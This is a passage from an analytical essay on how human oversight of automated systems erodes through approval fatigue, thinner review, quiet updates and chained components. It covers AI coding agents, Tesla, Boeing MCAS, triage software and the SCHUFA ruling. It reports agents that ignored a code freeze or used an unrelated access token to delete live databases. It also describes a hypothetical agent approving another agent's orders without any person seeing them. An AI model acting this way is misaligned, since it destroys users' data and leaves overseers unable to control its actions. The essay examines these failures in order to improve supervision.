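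More than 10% of Codex users have three or more agents running at once at some point each week, according to figures OpenAI published in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). The measures listed in the paper cover output, task length and running time, but not approvals or interruptions. Among OpenAI's own staff, the heaviest 1% of daily users regularly generate more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). That equals two and a half agents running around the clock, or six running through a ten-hour working day. Nobody can follow six agents step by step, so these users must be relying on something else, such as checking finished work.

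### Active monitoring or routine approval

Anthropic interprets its February figures as evidence of a change in how people supervise agents. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, requiring a human to approve every action would slow the work without necessarily making it safer, and what matters is whether someone is in a position to intervene.

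Practitioners' accounts give this some support. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of those surveyed, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 73.9% said they manually review agents' changes. One interviewee said that having to approve everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

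The other interpretation is that many users had already stopped checking requests when they turned the prompts off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the August announcement puts the share at 97%. Careful users of a good agent would also accept most requests, so these rates alone don't show that people had stopped reading them. But in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

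In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the organisers waited until partway through a coding session, then replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the earlier evidence that people miss more problems when problems are rare.

Suppose ordinary users do no better. About 86 of every 100 dangerous commands would get through with prompts on, and all 100 would get through with prompts off and nobody watching, an increase of about 16%. If the product's assurance assumed that users would catch 90% of dangerous commands, it allowed for only ten getting through. Most of the risk beyond that assumption would therefore be present while the prompts were still on and the product still appeared to have a human approver. Turning the prompts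 off would add comparatively little, and a user who then watched the agent could make up for it by catching only about 14% of dangerous commands.

Real users may well do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted commands were more obvious than many real mistakes. Anthropic reports that its automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that this was better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it still lets 11% through.

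Another experiment found that people approve actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including sorting email and arranging travel. Some approved each action, some relied on the assistant to ask when it was unsure, and some wrote standing rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues report that the standing rules blocked the least overreach. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far, partly because those who could write rules mostly chose "ask" and so still made their decisions while clicking through prompts.

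People are more critical when an agent asks them to approve a whole plan than when it asks about a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This fits the June study, in which users kept most of the planning for themselves. Reviewing plans is a real form of supervision, but it can't catch a harmful step that was never in the plan.

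Both interpretations may be right, since a user could click through prompts for months, turn them off and then start watching the agent's work. The disagreement is about how many errors people catch after the change. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% is weak evidence on this. The published rate covers all sessions, so some of the extra interruptions may come from experienced users who still approve actions by hand. The Decoder observed that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, users stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they step in with context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

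Users can intervene less often without paying less attention. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have been watching just as closely and found less to correct.

A better study would follow the same users before and after they turn prompts off, and record where the agent was working, since automatic approval exposes much less in a sandbox. It would also count interruptions separately for sessions without prompts and record whether each came before or after the harmful action. The most direct test would repeat the experiment with planted commands and add a group that watches an agent run without prompts. Anthropic's interpretation would have strong support if that group caught many more than 13.6%, but if it caught almost none, that would suggest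 users interrupt mostly to get the work done.

### More code and less review

A user who doesn't watch the agent can still check its work afterwards. In software companies this usually happens through *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that a colleague reviews before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI.

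| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output doubled, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same code repository than with a new feature. These results are important evidence against the expectation that less supervision quickly leads to more failures.

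It doesn't show that the thinner review was harmless. The company's volume of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, so the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. A reversal happens only when somebody notices a problem and chooses to fix it by undoing the change, and fewer people were now reading the code. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than new features, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new code. They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

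The reviewers seem to have lacked time rather than interest. Each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company had set a target for output but none for review, which is the pressure towards checking with less effort that Rasmussen described.

Open-source projects show a less even pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, a share that barely changed from early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active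 accounts produce it. Among accounts that run fleets of agents, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and it then fell below 30%.

### When an agent does damage

Reviewing finished code comes too late to stop an action that takes effect at once, such as deleting a database. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm and the rest as demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290. In one case, a Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The protection stayed off after that job, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

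Eighty of 290 reports is 28%, which is within the range of 20% to just over 40% that Anthropic found for the share of sessions with fully automatic approval. The reports therefore don't clearly show that damage is more common without prompts. The comparison is very rough, because the reports cover 13 products and many may not mention the setting. Prompts also failed in 31 reports, where the user had to judge a request that didn't make its effect clear.

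Some well-known incidents are less clear examples of this pattern. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit wiped entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives, as Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin had put the project under a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes, so the main failure was that the agent ignored an instruction, not that the user had stopped approving its actions. The developer Alexey Grigorev lost two and a half years of data when Claude Code ran destructive commands during a server migration. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributes the loss to over-reliance and insufficient safeguards. That description would apply equally whether Grigorev had turned off the approval prompt or had approved the commands without understanding them.

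The PocketOS incident of April 2026 shows a limit of active monitoring. Jer Crane, who was building the rental-management platform, had given a Cursor agent a routine task in a test environment. When a credential didn't match, the agent looked for a workaround and found an access token in an unrelated file, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026). It then deleted the company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). SecureWorld says the deletion happened with no warning and no human in the loop.

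Even someone watching the screen would have had to understand the command and stop it within nine seconds. Attention helps only if there is time to act, as is also true when a car suddenly sets off through a red light. A permission prompt gives the user that time because nothing happens until they answer, but it doesn't help if they approve by reflex. Monitoring can therefore replace approval for work that people can undo, such as most edits to code, but it is a poor substitute when an action is fast and permanent.

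Many practitioners seem to draw a similar distinction. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. Turning off every prompt removes those checks along with the trivial ones. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's API sample, a product that could identify them reliably would need to ask about only one action in 125. Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. That would make many deletions reversible, but because nobody can undo a leak, the agent would still need to ask before reading a password or a private key.

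## Updates that add autonomy under the same label

A maker can change the supervision of every copy of a product at once by releasing an update, whereas a user who turns off permission prompts changes it for only one agent. Some updates add functions, and others remove a reminder or a confirmation step that kept the user involved. Each update usually seems too small to justify reconsidering the product's classification.

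### How small changes add up

Suppose a rule requires a review whenever an update lowers the share of errors that users catch by more than 5 percentage points from the previous version. The approved version relied on users to catch 90% of errors. The maker then releases six updates, each of which lowers that share by 4 points. As in the earlier example, the system errs once in 1,000 outputs throughout.

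| Version | Catch rate | Fall since previous version | Fall since approval | Harmful errors per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 90% | – | – | 1.0 |
| Update 1 | 86% | 4 points | 4 points | 1.4 |
| Update 2 | 82% | 4 points | 8 points | 1.8 |
| Update 3 | 78% | 4 points | 12 points | 2.2 |
| Update 4 | 74% | 4 points | 16 points | 2.6 |
| Update 5 | 70% | 4 points | 20 points | 3.0 |
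| Update 6 | 66% | 4 points | 24 points | 3.4 |

None of the six updates triggers a review, yet the catch rate has fallen by 24 points and the risk is 3.4 times what the reviewers approved. If the rule compared each update with the approved version instead of the previous one, the second update would trigger a review, and the catch rate could never fall more than 5 points without one. Comparing each update with the previous version doesn't limit the total fall, because the maker can always release another update.

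A threshold in percentage points also treats all six steps as equal, although the first raises the risk by 40% and the sixth by 13%.

Small steps are also hard to measure. A tester would need to plant about 1,000 errors in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 86% at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 43 in each to detect a fall from 90% to 66%. A maker who tests each update against the previous one with 200 planted errors will usually find no significant difference, and can truthfully report that result for six updates in a row.

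### A safety analysis of an earlier version

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a system being expanded beyond what its hazard assessment covered. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, with a limit of about 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, with a limit there of 2.5 degrees, roughly four times as much. Indonesia's accident investigators give both figures in their 2019 final report on Lion Air Flight 610.

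Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter it, according to the NTSB's 2019 review of the aircraft's certification. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and had called the result catastrophic.

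The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents detailing the increase in MCAS's authority over the aircraft. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general they did not. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each of two aircraft repeatedly set off MCAS. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

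Unlike in the worked example, the limit on MCAS rose in one large step, before the FAA approved the aircraft. The fourfold increase would have exceeded any sensible threshold, but the responsible engineers did not know to apply one. The pilots had not grown complacent either, since Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. In both cases, nobody with the authority to reject the assumption about human supervision checked it against the finished system.

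### Tesla's software from 2015 to 2026

Tesla has changed its driver assistance software many times since 2015, but the software has remained at Level 2. On 26 October 2018, the company introduced Navigate on Autopilot (Autoblog, 2018). The feature guided the car from a highway's on-ramp to its off-ramp "with driver supervision" (Tesla, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Tesla rolling out new navigation feature for Autopilot*, 2018). It took interchanges and exits, and suggested lane changes that the driver had to confirm with the turn stalk.

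Less than six months later, Tesla made the confirmation optional. Tesla reported in *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* (2019) that customers had driven more than 66 million miles with the feature and that it had successfully made more than 9 million suggested lane changes. That count excludes the suggestions drivers declined, which would have shown how often the confirmation prevented a mistake. In Feng and colleagues' terms for AI agents, a driver who turned off the confirmation moved from approving lane changes towards observing them.

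By late 2020 Tesla was piloting a version for city streets. It told California's Department of Motor Vehicles in a November letter what the software could not recognise or respond to, including construction zones, emergency vehicles and debris on the road, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). Tesla wrote in a December letter, quoted by The Deep Dive, that the final release would still be Level 2 because the company expected no change that would shift responsibility for the whole driving task to the system.

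Tesla had therefore decided the finished product's automation level while the software still could not handle a construction zone. In August 2026, TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* described a Model Y with Full Self-Driving that passed a construction zone in San Francisco, climbed a hill through city streets and parked at the top. The car was at Level 2, like the 2020 pilot, and its owner, an Uber driver, estimated that he relied on the software about 95% of the time.

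Tesla has also both tightened and loosened its safeguards on the driver. When Autopilot first came out, it warned the driver after about three minutes without torque on the steering wheel. Tesla later cut this to 30 seconds, but the interval kept changing between updates, as Jake Fisher of the testing organisation Consumer Reports told Krisher in *Tesla is allowing no-hands driving with Autopilot for longer periods*.

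In 2023 NHTSA learned that some customers' Teslas had a setting that let drivers use Autopilot for extended periods without any prompt to touch the wheel. On 26 July, NHTSA (2023) ordered Tesla to explain the setting under oath, with penalties of up to $26,315 a day for not answering in full. The agency warned that the "relaxation of controls" could lead drivers to pay less attention. Its questions included how many cars had the setting switched on, why Tesla had put it in consumers' cars and what the company had learned from its use. Insurance Journal (2023) noted that the order did not force a recall. NHTSA issued the order only after the software was on the road and the public had found out about the setting.

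An update can reduce prompts without weakening supervision. Fisher suggested that Tesla might have relaxed the prompts because it had started watching drivers with cabin cameras, which he considered a better method. Tesla openly made that change for FSD in May 2024, five months after the Autopilot recall. In version 12.4, the monitoring "primarily relies on the cabin camera", according to release notes quoted by Electrek (2024). Drivers no longer had to nudge the wheel, but they had to keep their eyes visible to the camera, without sunglasses or low-brimmed hats (Tesla North, *2024.15.5 Release Notes*, 2024). Because a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where a driver is looking, this update may well have caught a larger share of inattentive drivers.

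The 2025 changes are harder to defend on those grounds. In September, a hacker who studies Tesla's code found that a new release suggested FSD when it detected signs of drowsiness or lane drift, with messages such as "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist", according to CleanTechnica (2025). In an email to Tesla, apparently about the same messages, NHTSA objected that they recommended the system when the driver "may not be capable of continuous supervision". The agency also cited Tesla's statement in August that a coming update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

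The assurance for a Level 2 system does not cover a driver who cannot supervise, so any claim that FSD makes drowsy drivers safer would need its own evidence. Tesla could argue that a driver drifting out of the lane is already in danger, and that FSD may well steer better than someone half asleep. That could be true for the next few minutes, but the evidence would also have to count the people who set off tired because they expect the car to help.

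On 4 December 2025, an X user asked Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, whether FSD version 14.2.1 allowed texting while driving. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." A month earlier, he had told shareholders that Tesla would look closely at its safety statistics and then allow texting at the wheel (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). This was illegal in nearly every US state, and the Model Y manual still instructed drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features.

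Alexandra Mueller, the IIHS scientist who led the survey of Level 2 users, told Rogelberg that once drivers text, "all your safety assessments on the technology don't apply anymore". Those assessments assumed an attentive driver, so her objection holds even if FSD had become much better by then.

The users can change as well as the software. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Tesla has advertised FSD to older people as a way to keep their independence, including with a July 2026 video of a 93-year-old driver. A new version being rolled out that November still required the driver to watch the road. Some older people drive well and gain a lot from the help. But those who want FSD because their sight or reactions have declined will correct fewer of its errors, even if they never look away. This lowers *r*, the share of errors that an attentive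 driver can correct in time, without any change to the code.

Meanwhile, Tesla's product names have become more cautious. The company added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving" after California regulators accused it of misleading customers. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026 after Germany objected to the old name, which Tesla still uses in the United States.

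The driver's tasks shrank while the label stayed the same, but nobody has published the share of errors that drivers caught before and after any of these updates. It is therefore unknown whether that share fell with each one, and the 2024 camera update may have raised it. Regulators have come closest to a cumulative comparison in the investigation of FSD's traffic violations. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla to describe every change related to the suspected defect "from the start of production to date" and to assess how each affected safety. The request doesn't cover other changes, and it came after crashes had prompted an investigation.

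### When Level 2 looks like a robotaxi

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, uses "Level 2+" for systems that do much more than follow a lane, for instance by turning at intersections and stopping for red lights. SAE International's standard prohibits the plus sign, but people still use the term. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman argues that such a car may be indistinguishable in practice from a robotaxi, a Level 4 vehicle. It stays at Level 2 because the maker says that a human supervisor is responsible for safety. Even a car that crossed the United States without an intervention would still be at Level 2 if its maker intended someone to supervise it.

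Because a system's level depends on its maker's design intent, the maker can automate one driving task after another without the level changing. Many US states regulate automated vehicles only from Level 3 up, which gives makers an incentive to stay below it. Koopman calls this the "Level 2 loophole". He would close it by also regulating the most advanced Level 2 features, especially where someone supervises the car remotely.

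A company can also use the Level 2 label sincerely. If it knows its software makes dangerous errors, it ought to require supervision, and calling the car Level 4 would make it less safe. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, according to earlier *Fortune* reporting that Osmonbekov cites. *Fortune* put that at about eight times the average rate for American drivers. The true gap is probably smaller, because ordinary drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, but the figures give little reason to think that Tesla has a finished Level 4 system and is labeling it Level 2.

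Koopman's more troubling point is that each new function can change what the driver expects the car to handle. A driver whose car never tries to stop at traffic lights knows to handle every one, but a driver whose car stops at nearly all of them learns to expect it to stop. Koopman considers the second car arguably more dangerous. This could happen if the driver catches too few of the lights the car misses.

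Suppose a careful driver runs one red light in 100,000. An update then makes the car stop automatically at 999 of every 1,000. To keep the risk where it was, the driver must now catch 99 of every 100 failures, although each one comes after about a thousand correct stops. If the driver catches only half, the car will run 50 red lights in 100,000 instead of one. If later updates reduce the failures to one in 100,000, the car will match the careful driver without supervision. The versions in between are dangerous because the feature works often enough that the driver comes to trust it, but still fails too often to be left unsupervised.

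These numbers are invented, and a real driver makes more mistakes when tired or distracted, which lowers the standard the software has to meet. But the example shows why a feature list is a poor guide to the size of an update. "Stops at traffic lights" changes the driver's job from stopping at every light to noticing the rare light at which the car won't stop, even though it sounds like help for the driver.

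### Rules that widen the category

Regulators can also change what a category allows. UN Regulation 171 sets the conditions for approving driver control assistance systems, in which the driver stays responsible. Many countries outside the United States apply UN vehicle regulations. In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles considered a third version of Regulation 171, known as the 02 series of amendments.

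According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the draft covers manoeuvres that the system starts by itself, both away from highways and while the car is not asking the driver to keep hands on the wheel. In exchange, it requires more of the maker, including better detection of disengaged drivers, proof that drivers can control the car in complex situations, and monitoring after approval.

Norway's representative welcomed the stricter driver monitoring but said that the extensions for hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The working party adopted the draft anyway and sent it to the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June.

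The discussion before that decision resembles the worked example. China's representative asked why the regulation changed so often and whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway's representative asked something similar. According to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, the chair of the task force that drafted the amendments answered that each phase added use cases and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the previous one. The working party's chair reminded delegations that any such regulation was expected to improve safety, and invited them all to send data. In May, when experts discussed extending the rules to "highway-like" roads, Norway again asked what the safety benefit would be.

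The task force chair's answer is reasonable, since an amendment that permits a new use doesn't imply that the old rules failed. But if each version is based on the previous one, delegates may never ask how much the driver's role has changed since the first. China's question was an attempt to make that comparison, which required data on real use that the working party was still requesting.

A maker that wants the wider permissions has to obtain approval under the new version, so the assured level rises by a public decision, with added safeguards. This is therefore not level drift in the strict sense, but the label "assistance" now covers a smaller human role than before. The boundary between assistance and full automation matters more now that a UN body has adopted separate global rules for fully automated vehicles, on 24 June 2026. Those rules take effect in January 2027 and require audited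 safety management, continuous monitoring and data recording, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). A system still classed as assistance can leave the final responsibility with the driver.

### Note-taking software that starts to give advice

In medicine, the clearest candidate for this kind of growth is the *ambient scribe*, software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. It starts by producing a transcript. Later versions may summarise the conversation, add diagnostic codes for billing, suggest a diagnosis the doctor hasn't mentioned, and prepare a blood test order that the doctor can place with one click. These functions can all appear in the same window, under the same product name, through updates that the hospital doesn't install itself.

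NHS England, which runs the health service in England, published guidance on these products in April 2025. Under the guidance, software that only transcribes speech is generally not a medical device, but a product that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is. A hospital that bought a transcription tool may therefore be using a medical device after an early update in that sequence. NHS England also expects the organisation using the product to assess its clinical safety, in addition to the supplier's assessment.

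Suppliers and clinicians did not always follow the guidance. In June 2025 NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, warned NHS organisations that non-compliant products were in wide use and that summarising tools needed at least Class I medical device status. In January 2026 NHS England introduced a national registry of suppliers, who certify their own compliance.

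Class I is the lowest class, in which the maker declares that the product meets the rules. Software that makes a diagnosis can belong to a higher class, for which an outside body has to assess it. The step from summarising to suggesting diagnoses may therefore matter more for assurance than the step from transcript to summary, but it's also harder to notice. A summary that lists "possible causes discussed" reports the conversation. If the doctor discussed two causes and the software adds a third under the same heading, it has begun to give advice.

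Each step also changes what the doctor has to check. A doctor can spot an error in a transcript because it conflicts with what they heard a few minutes ago. Checking a suggested diagnosis takes clinical reasoning about what might be missing. If the software also drafted the note, the two can share an error. For example, if the note omits that a patient's headache began suddenly, a suggestion of migraine will agree with it, and a doctor who checks one against the other will find nothing wrong. The rate at which doctors catch transcript errors therefore can't be assumed to hold for suggested diagnoses.

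Summaries and suggestions could still make care safer by reminding a tired doctor of a test or freeing time to listen to the patient. That depends on how doctors use them, and an assurance written for a typing aid contains no evidence about such use.

### The case for frequent updates

Makers have a strong argument for updating often and without waiting for permission, because updates also repair faults and waiting would delay the repairs. Besides dealing with the Maryland intersection where FSD had run red lights, Tesla began work on an update to better detect poor visibility the day after it told NHTSA about a fatal November 2023 crash, the agency says. But Tesla made that report seven months after the crash, and in March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when the update had gone out or which cars had it.

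In the worked example, where the catch rate falls from 90% to 66%, the risk stays at the approved level if the system's own error rate drops from one in 1,000 to about one in 3,400. Each of the six updates would have to remove about 18% of the remaining errors on average. That is plausible for software that improves quickly, and a maker who achieved it could fairly say that the updates had not increased the risk. But the maker would have to measure both rates against the approved version to say so with any confidence.

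Reviewing every update could easily do more harm than good. Suppose nine of ten updates would each prevent one injury a month, and the tenth introduces a fault. If a review delays all ten by three months, 27 people suffer injuries that the good updates would have prevented. The delay is worthwhile only if the faulty update would have injured more than 27 people before the maker noticed and withdrew it. A fault that injures five people a month would justify the delay if it went unnoticed for a year, since it would injure 60 people, but not if it came to light within a month.

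The answer therefore depends on how quickly people notice a bad update. If an update makes cars run red lights, people complain within days, but one that makes drivers a little less attentive may go unnoticed for months, because each driver still sees almost nothing go wrong. The makers' argument is strongest for updates that fix the system's own errors and weakest for those that remove a prompt or confirmation, or give the system a task the user used to perform. Some regulators already let makers agree certain changes in advance, which avoids some of the delay.

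The distinction isn't always clear, because a repair that makes the system more reliable can also make drivers less attentive. A maker could release such a repair immediately, then test how many of the remaining errors drivers catch. Comparing the result with that of the approved version would keep a long series of small changes from going unnoticed.

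## Advice that becomes a decision inside a larger system

Connecting a system's output to other software can make the system more autonomous, even if it hasn't been updated and its users are as careful as before, because the software now automatically takes a step that a person used to take. The maker's test results are still accurate for the component, but they don't cover a workflow in which nobody reads its output.

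### One triage score in two workflows

Suppose a regulator approves software that ranks medical cases by urgency, on the assumption that a clinician will read every case. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are serious. The software ranks 8,000 cases as low risk, including five of the serious ones, and ranks the other 95 serious cases as high risk. Assume for simplicity that clinicians recognise all 95 serious cases ranked high and four of the five ranked low. The hospital later sets its records system to file low-risk cases without a clinician reading them.

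| | Clinician reads every case | Records system files low-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to read | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Serious cases ranked low | 5 | 5 |
| Of these, found by a reader | 4 | 0 |
| Serious cases missed | 1 | 5 |

The number of missed cases rises fivefold because the catch rate for serious cases that the software ranks low drops from 80% to zero. The software ranks every case as before, and its sensitivity is 95% in both columns.

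The software ranks five in every 100 serious cases low. This figure is more useful than the share of low-ranked cases that are harmless, which is 99.94% and may have reassured the hospital. Serious cases are so rare that about 99% of 8,000 cases picked at random would be harmless too. To miss only one case with automatic filing, the software would have to rank no more than one in 100 serious cases low. To be 95% confident that it does, a tester would need about 300 serious cases in a row without a mistake. Since about one case in 100 is serious, that means collecting about 30,000 cases.

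Automatic filing could still be the right choice. People often miss rare targets, so readers may well find fewer than four of the five serious cases among 8,000. If they would find only one, filing adds one missed case instead of four. Readers with 2,000 cases instead of 10,000 also have more time for each, and may catch serious cases they would otherwise have missed. The hospital in the example has made this trade-off without measuring its effects, whereas the Swedish breast-screening trial measured a similar one before health services adopted it widely.

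### Removing the reader

The simplest way to turn a score into a decision is to set a threshold. *Die Prüfung kam vor der Frage* (2026), a German blog post, describes how online shops query a credit agency in the background before the customer has chosen how to pay. Depending on the result, the shop either offers payment by invoice or instalments or leaves those options off the page. The customer doesn't learn that anyone has assessed their credit. In November 2026 the conference of Germany's data protection authorities declared the practice generally unlawful. Shops may normally run the check only after a customer chooses a payment method that carries a risk of non-payment. The authorities also want credit agencies to design their products to prevent unlawful queries as far as possible, which gives the agencies some responsibility for how shops connect to them.

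A ranked queue can leave cases unread even without a threshold. Suppose 1,000 cases arrive each week and a hospital department has time to read 900. If staff read them in order of arrival, everyone's wait grows and people soon complain. If staff read them in order of risk score, urgent cases move quickly while the lowest-ranked 100 stay at the bottom, and more join them every week. The hospital bought the score to set the reading order, but with a permanent backlog it also determines which cases nobody reads, although no manager chose that.

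Another way is to have a second model do the reviewing. AI was already reviewing most code changes at the company whose developers doubled their output. A model can be a better reviewer than a person, and Anthropic's automatic check blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than its human testers refused. But a reviewing model may miss the same errors that the first model makes. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and the reviewing model catches 90% of errors in general tests. At that rate, ten errors would get through. But if half of the 100 come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the reviewer misses all 50 of those and five of the rest, so 55 get through.

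When one agent calls another, the human role can disappear even though both products keep their approval steps. Suppose a purchasing agent must ask its user before placing an order, and a company connects it to a planning agent told to get the office restocked by Friday. When the purchasing agent asks for approval, the planning agent grants it so that it can finish its task. The log then shows every order as approved, although no person has seen any of the orders.

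Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, issued by an outside body, that would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate. For example, a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations in which the agent may need approval. But what they call the "user" can be another agent, so a certificate meant to guarantee human supervision would have to require that the approver be a person and lapse if that changes.

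Errors also accumulate along a chain. Suppose ten components are each right 99% of the time, their errors are independent, and any uncorrected error makes the final result wrong. If a person checks each output and catches 90% of the errors, about 1% of final results are wrong. Without those checks, 9.6% are wrong, even though every supplier can show that its component performs as well as it did in testing.

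### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a supplier in this position under data protection law in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a private German company, supplies banks and other businesses with scores that predict whether a person will repay a loan. It bases each score on the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions about contracts.

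OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That article prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that national or EU law authorises with safeguards, or that the person explicitly consents to.

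SCHUFA doesn't lend money or refuse loans, and a bank is free to ignore its score. This gives some force to the argument that the score is only preparation for the bank's decision, so Article 22 doesn't apply to SCHUFA. But the CJEU saw that accepting this argument would leave a gap. OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. She could ask the bank, but the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

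The CJEU therefore examined the score itself against three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. For the third condition, a significant effect, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the duties under Article 22 then fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

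Unlike SAE levels or the American exemption for clinical software, this test classifies a system by how people actually rely on it, so the system's effective level of autonomy determines which rules apply. SCHUFA may have meant its score as information for a bank to consider, but that intention doesn't help it if banks nearly always refuse loans to people with low scores. It also doesn't seem to matter that a bank employee signs the refusal, because the court applied the word "solely" to the calculation of the score.

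Classifying a calculation by how much its user relies on it creates uncertainty. The same calculation can be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does, and the judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Agreement between score and outcome is also an imperfect measure of reliance. If a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores, it might be following the score, or it might have refused 90 of them anyway because of their income and existing debts. To tell these apart, someone would have to see what the bank decides without the score.

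### Proving reliance from outside

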